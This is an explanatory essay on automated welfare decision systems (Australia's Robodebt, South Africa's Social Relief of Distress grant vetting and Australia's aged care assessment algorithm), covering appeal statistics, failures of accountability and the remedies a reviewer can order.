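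The reasons people win appeals matter more than either percentage. If 300 of the 400 winners won because the same calculation was wrong, the agency should assume it is also wrong for people who never appealed.

### Robodebt after September 2016

Soon after Robodebt's full rollout in September 2016, the Department of Human Services was sending up to 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. The increase was obvious, but it alarmed nobody in charge because ministers had approved the scheme to produce it.

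Within four months, by the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the accuracy of averaging and suggesting that it might be unlawful, according to NACC. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 and hired PwC, but it did both to fix operational problems, and neither step addressed whether a yearly average could prove a debt.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could answer that question, and in some cases it did. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against averaging in 2017 as a member of the tribunal, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the government gamed this kind of review to avoid accountability. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings on benefits. An appeal by the government would have led to a public ruling at the next level, but the government accepted each loss without appealing and went on averaging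 other people's income.

Those rulings should have stopped the scheme. An average that can't prove one person's debt can't prove the debts of others billed the same way. A first-level ruling did not bind the department in other cases, so officials were entitled to think the tribunal was wrong, but if they did, they had good reason to test that view on appeal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was in a good position to connect the cases and opened an investigation early in 2017. On January 16, Serena Wilson of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention her department's 2014 legal advice against averaging. The department later handed over that advice together with new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. It added an explanation that the Royal Commission found false in three respects:

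- Human Services had changed how it would use averaging after Social Services objected in 2015.
- Because of that change, Social Services no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation.
- The 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

The 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have exposed the third statement, because they described the scheme now running. The Royal Commission found that the department had deliberately withheld those instructions. NACC later found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared her colleague Catherine Halbert of corruption, although the Royal Commission had concluded that Halbert also knowingly misled the Ombudsman.

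In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy, and the online system resumed. The government could now use the report to defend the program against the complaints that had helped prompt the investigation. iTnews' *robodebt* coverage reports that in October the government refused to halt the program, saying there was "no evidence" to support stopping it.

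Other warnings went unheeded. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful. Carney writes that ministers deflected the "#NotMyDebt" social media campaign, and that parliamentary committees had neither the expert submissions nor the staff to find the legal flaw.

The courts finally ended it after Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts, sued with the help of a legal aid office. The government's Solicitor-General advised against averaging in September 2019, and on November 27 the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful, with the government's agreement. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 case about unemployment payments for school leavers, in which Australia's High Court ruled against the government within months.

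In May 2020 the government said it would pay back A$721 million. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin, and agreed to pay another A$112 million in compensation. After group members appealed, arguing that the settlement was inadequate, the government offered another A$475 million in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved the payment on June 23, 2026.

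Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or write off. Compensation and legal costs bring the total to about A$2.4 billion. That is more than twice the A$1.1 billion in gross savings officials had promised, although part of the total is uncollected debt that the government wrote off.

None of the earlier signals stopped Robodebt because almost everyone who received them relied on the two departments to explain the law. An ombudsman or auditor in the same position should ask for the instructions behind any legal advice, get a separate legal opinion, and collect the tribunal rulings that went against the agency. Someone could still have lied to the Ombudsman, but these checks would have made the lie much easier to catch.

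### South Africa's grant for people without income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million adults. The social security agency, SASSA, vets applicants by data matching. It searches for their names in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks banks how much money they have received. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month doesn't qualify.

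Suppose a man's sister sends him R700 to pay their mother's clinic bill. He can't spend the money on himself, but the bank check counts it as his income and he loses the grant. When he appeals, he can't show SASSA the bill because the regulations don't allow new evidence.

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled against this system in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He recorded that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. He found the bank check unfair because it ignored the purpose of a deposit, and held that only money received regularly counts as income. He also rejected online-only applications because many intended recipients have no smartphone. He agreed with the government that a benefit on this scale needs safeguards, but concluded that the government was using these safeguards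 to exclude eligible people and save money.

The case shows that the first signal can easily fail. In April 2022 new regulations made applications online-only, gave the bank check priority over the databases and reduced the income limit to R350.

| | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
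| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals fell by almost half in a month, but the share of applications approved didn't change, so anyone watching only the refusal rate would have missed the drop. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital application process, but the lower income limit took effect at the same time, and the figures don't distinguish their effects. The limit rose to R624 that August, which probably explains part of the recovery.

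The appeal figures are also easy to misread. At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing in August 2026, Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two groups that brought the case, said there were a million appeals a month and that 99 percent failed (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Because the appeal repeats the same checks, this failure rate is very weak evidence that the agency is nearly always right, though a rate that high would normally suggest it. Many of the appeals presumably come from the same people month after month.

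Brickhill also cited sources suggesting that as many as 33 percent of applicants are wrongly excluded. An earlier university estimate put false rejections at 35 percent, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate was based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, so it makes a high error rate plausible but isn't a count of wrong decisions.

The government defended the system on grounds of scale, cost and fraud. Its lawyers said about 15 million people were in the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. They acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and correct the information. They also pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, but Brickhill said only some offices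 had them. The National Treasury put the cost of the wider relief at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Most of the dispute over cost concerns the size of the grant and the income limit, so cost is a weaker reason for keeping a check that misreads a deposit.

As of November 25, 2026, the appeal court had not ruled. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the policy meant to replace it is on hold until the court rules.

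### Australia's aged care and disability tools

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool classifies how much government-funded help an older person needs at home and how urgently. An assessor visits the person and enters their answers, and an algorithm produces the classification. Until November 1, 2025, the assessor could override it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and that the change took effect as part of Support at Home, a much larger reform of home care under a new Aged Care Act. This is a clear example of bundling, since the removal of human judgment was one part of a broader service reform.

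The tool quickly drew complaints, and by April 2026 there were hundreds, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). But the Ombudsman at first examined only the complaints, not the tool. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the tool to Robodebt. Officials admitted to a Senate committee that nobody had trialed the algorithm before the rollout, according to the consumer website Aged Care Guide.

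The same website gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review: 92 decisions affirmed, 132 changed or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn, and 102 from people with no legal standing. The success rate is about 24% if all requests are counted, and about 59% if withdrawn requests and those from people without standing are excluded.

| Requests counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only those that ended in a decision (224) | 59% |
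| Those and the withdrawn ones (439) | 30% |
| All of them (541) | 24% |

A critic could cite the first figure, and the department could cite the last. A reviewer would need to know why 215 people withdrew to choose between them. Some may have got what they wanted informally, while others may have been too ill to continue. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by the opposition politician Webster, says that review requests rose nearly six-fold in a year. That is a strong signal if the number of assessments stayed about the same.

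The government's main argument for the tool is that people with the same needs should get the same help wherever they live, which assessors using their own judgment may not achieve. But a consistent tool can still give everyone too little. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate assessments, each with its own errors, and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need. It also warns that the algorithm may allocate less money than experts would.

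The harm a component causes is hard to separate from the harm caused by the wider reform. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) says the program is often accelerating people's decline, but the submission lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher prices and the co-payment structure.

The government has made concessions in stages. It set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. By early July 2026, the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised human oversight of contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

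The Ombudsman widened the investigation to the tool itself and reported in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm.

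This is much faster than in Robodebt, where the Ombudsman defended the system in its first report. Even so, people with an unusual illness will have waited 14 months for a way around the algorithm. Carney asks what would happen to a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, and doubts that the old system of accountability would have ended it without a change of government. The aged care tool comes close to being such a scheme, because the dispute is mainly about whether its results are reasonable.

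There is less to measure in disability support. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, Chaney (2026) criticizes new tools in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. She says they leave little room for human override, but gives no figures on errors or appeals. The government says its new disability assessments are a fairer and more consistent way to set budgets, much as it argues in aged care. Its promised general framework for automated decisions contains no rules yet. A reviewer could start now by recording each person's budget before and after the new assessment, because that comparison will be hard to reconstruct once the old plans have expired.

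### What a reviewer can order

A reviewer who finds these signals can order a pause on adverse outcomes only, so that approvals and payments continue without shutting down the whole system. SASSA's lawyer told the appeal court that payments would stop if judges changed the vetting, because the agency would have to redesign an online-only program. Under a limited pause, current recipients who fail a check would keep the grant until somebody resolves their case. If 500,000 people a month failed the checks, paying them all for one extra month would cost R185 million, about half a percent of the grant's R33.6 billion budget for 2024–25. Some of that money would go to people who don't qualify. In a debt scheme, the pause has to cover collection as well as new demands, or people will keep paying debts that the agency already doubts.

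Restoring human judgment takes much more staff time in some systems than in others. In aged care, the assessor has already met the person, so an override takes a few minutes. The department could protect consistency by requiring written reasons and comparing how often each assessor overrides the tool. The warning about paralysis has some merit in South Africa, where a million appeals a month at ten minutes each would take nearly 170,000 hours, or more than 1,000 full-time employees. SASSA would do better to remove the main causes of wrong refusals first, by letting people explain a one-off deposit and ignoring databases it knows are out of date. Staff could then judge the remaining cases.

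To learn how many past decisions were wrong, the agency should re-examine a random sample of all adverse decisions, including those nobody appealed. If officers check 400 and find 80 wrong, the error rate is probably between 16 and 24 percent. Across 200,000 decisions, that means 32,000 to 48,000 people. The sample will not include people who gave up before applying, who could number in the millions in South Africa.

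Because care needs have no single correct answer, two experienced assessors could each classify the same people without seeing the algorithm's results. If they disagree with each other in 15 percent of cases but with the algorithm in 35 percent, the algorithm is adding errors. If the algorithm gave less help than the assessors did in most of those disagreements, it is also saving money at the expense of older people.

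The agency should then repay people without making them apply. It knows whom it charged, and people who never answered the first letter are unlikely to answer one offering a refund, which may look like a scam. If 10,000 people each wrongly paid 1,000 and only 30 percent of them applied, the agency would keep 7 million that it had no right to collect. Australia's refund covered every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so it probably also went to some people who really had been overpaid. That was reasonable, because the alternative was to make hundreds of thousands of others prove their innocence a second time.

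Repayment works less well when someone was denied a service, because money can't make up for a year without help in the shower. In those cases the agency should reassess people at once, starting with those the algorithm placed furthest below the assessor's own judgment.
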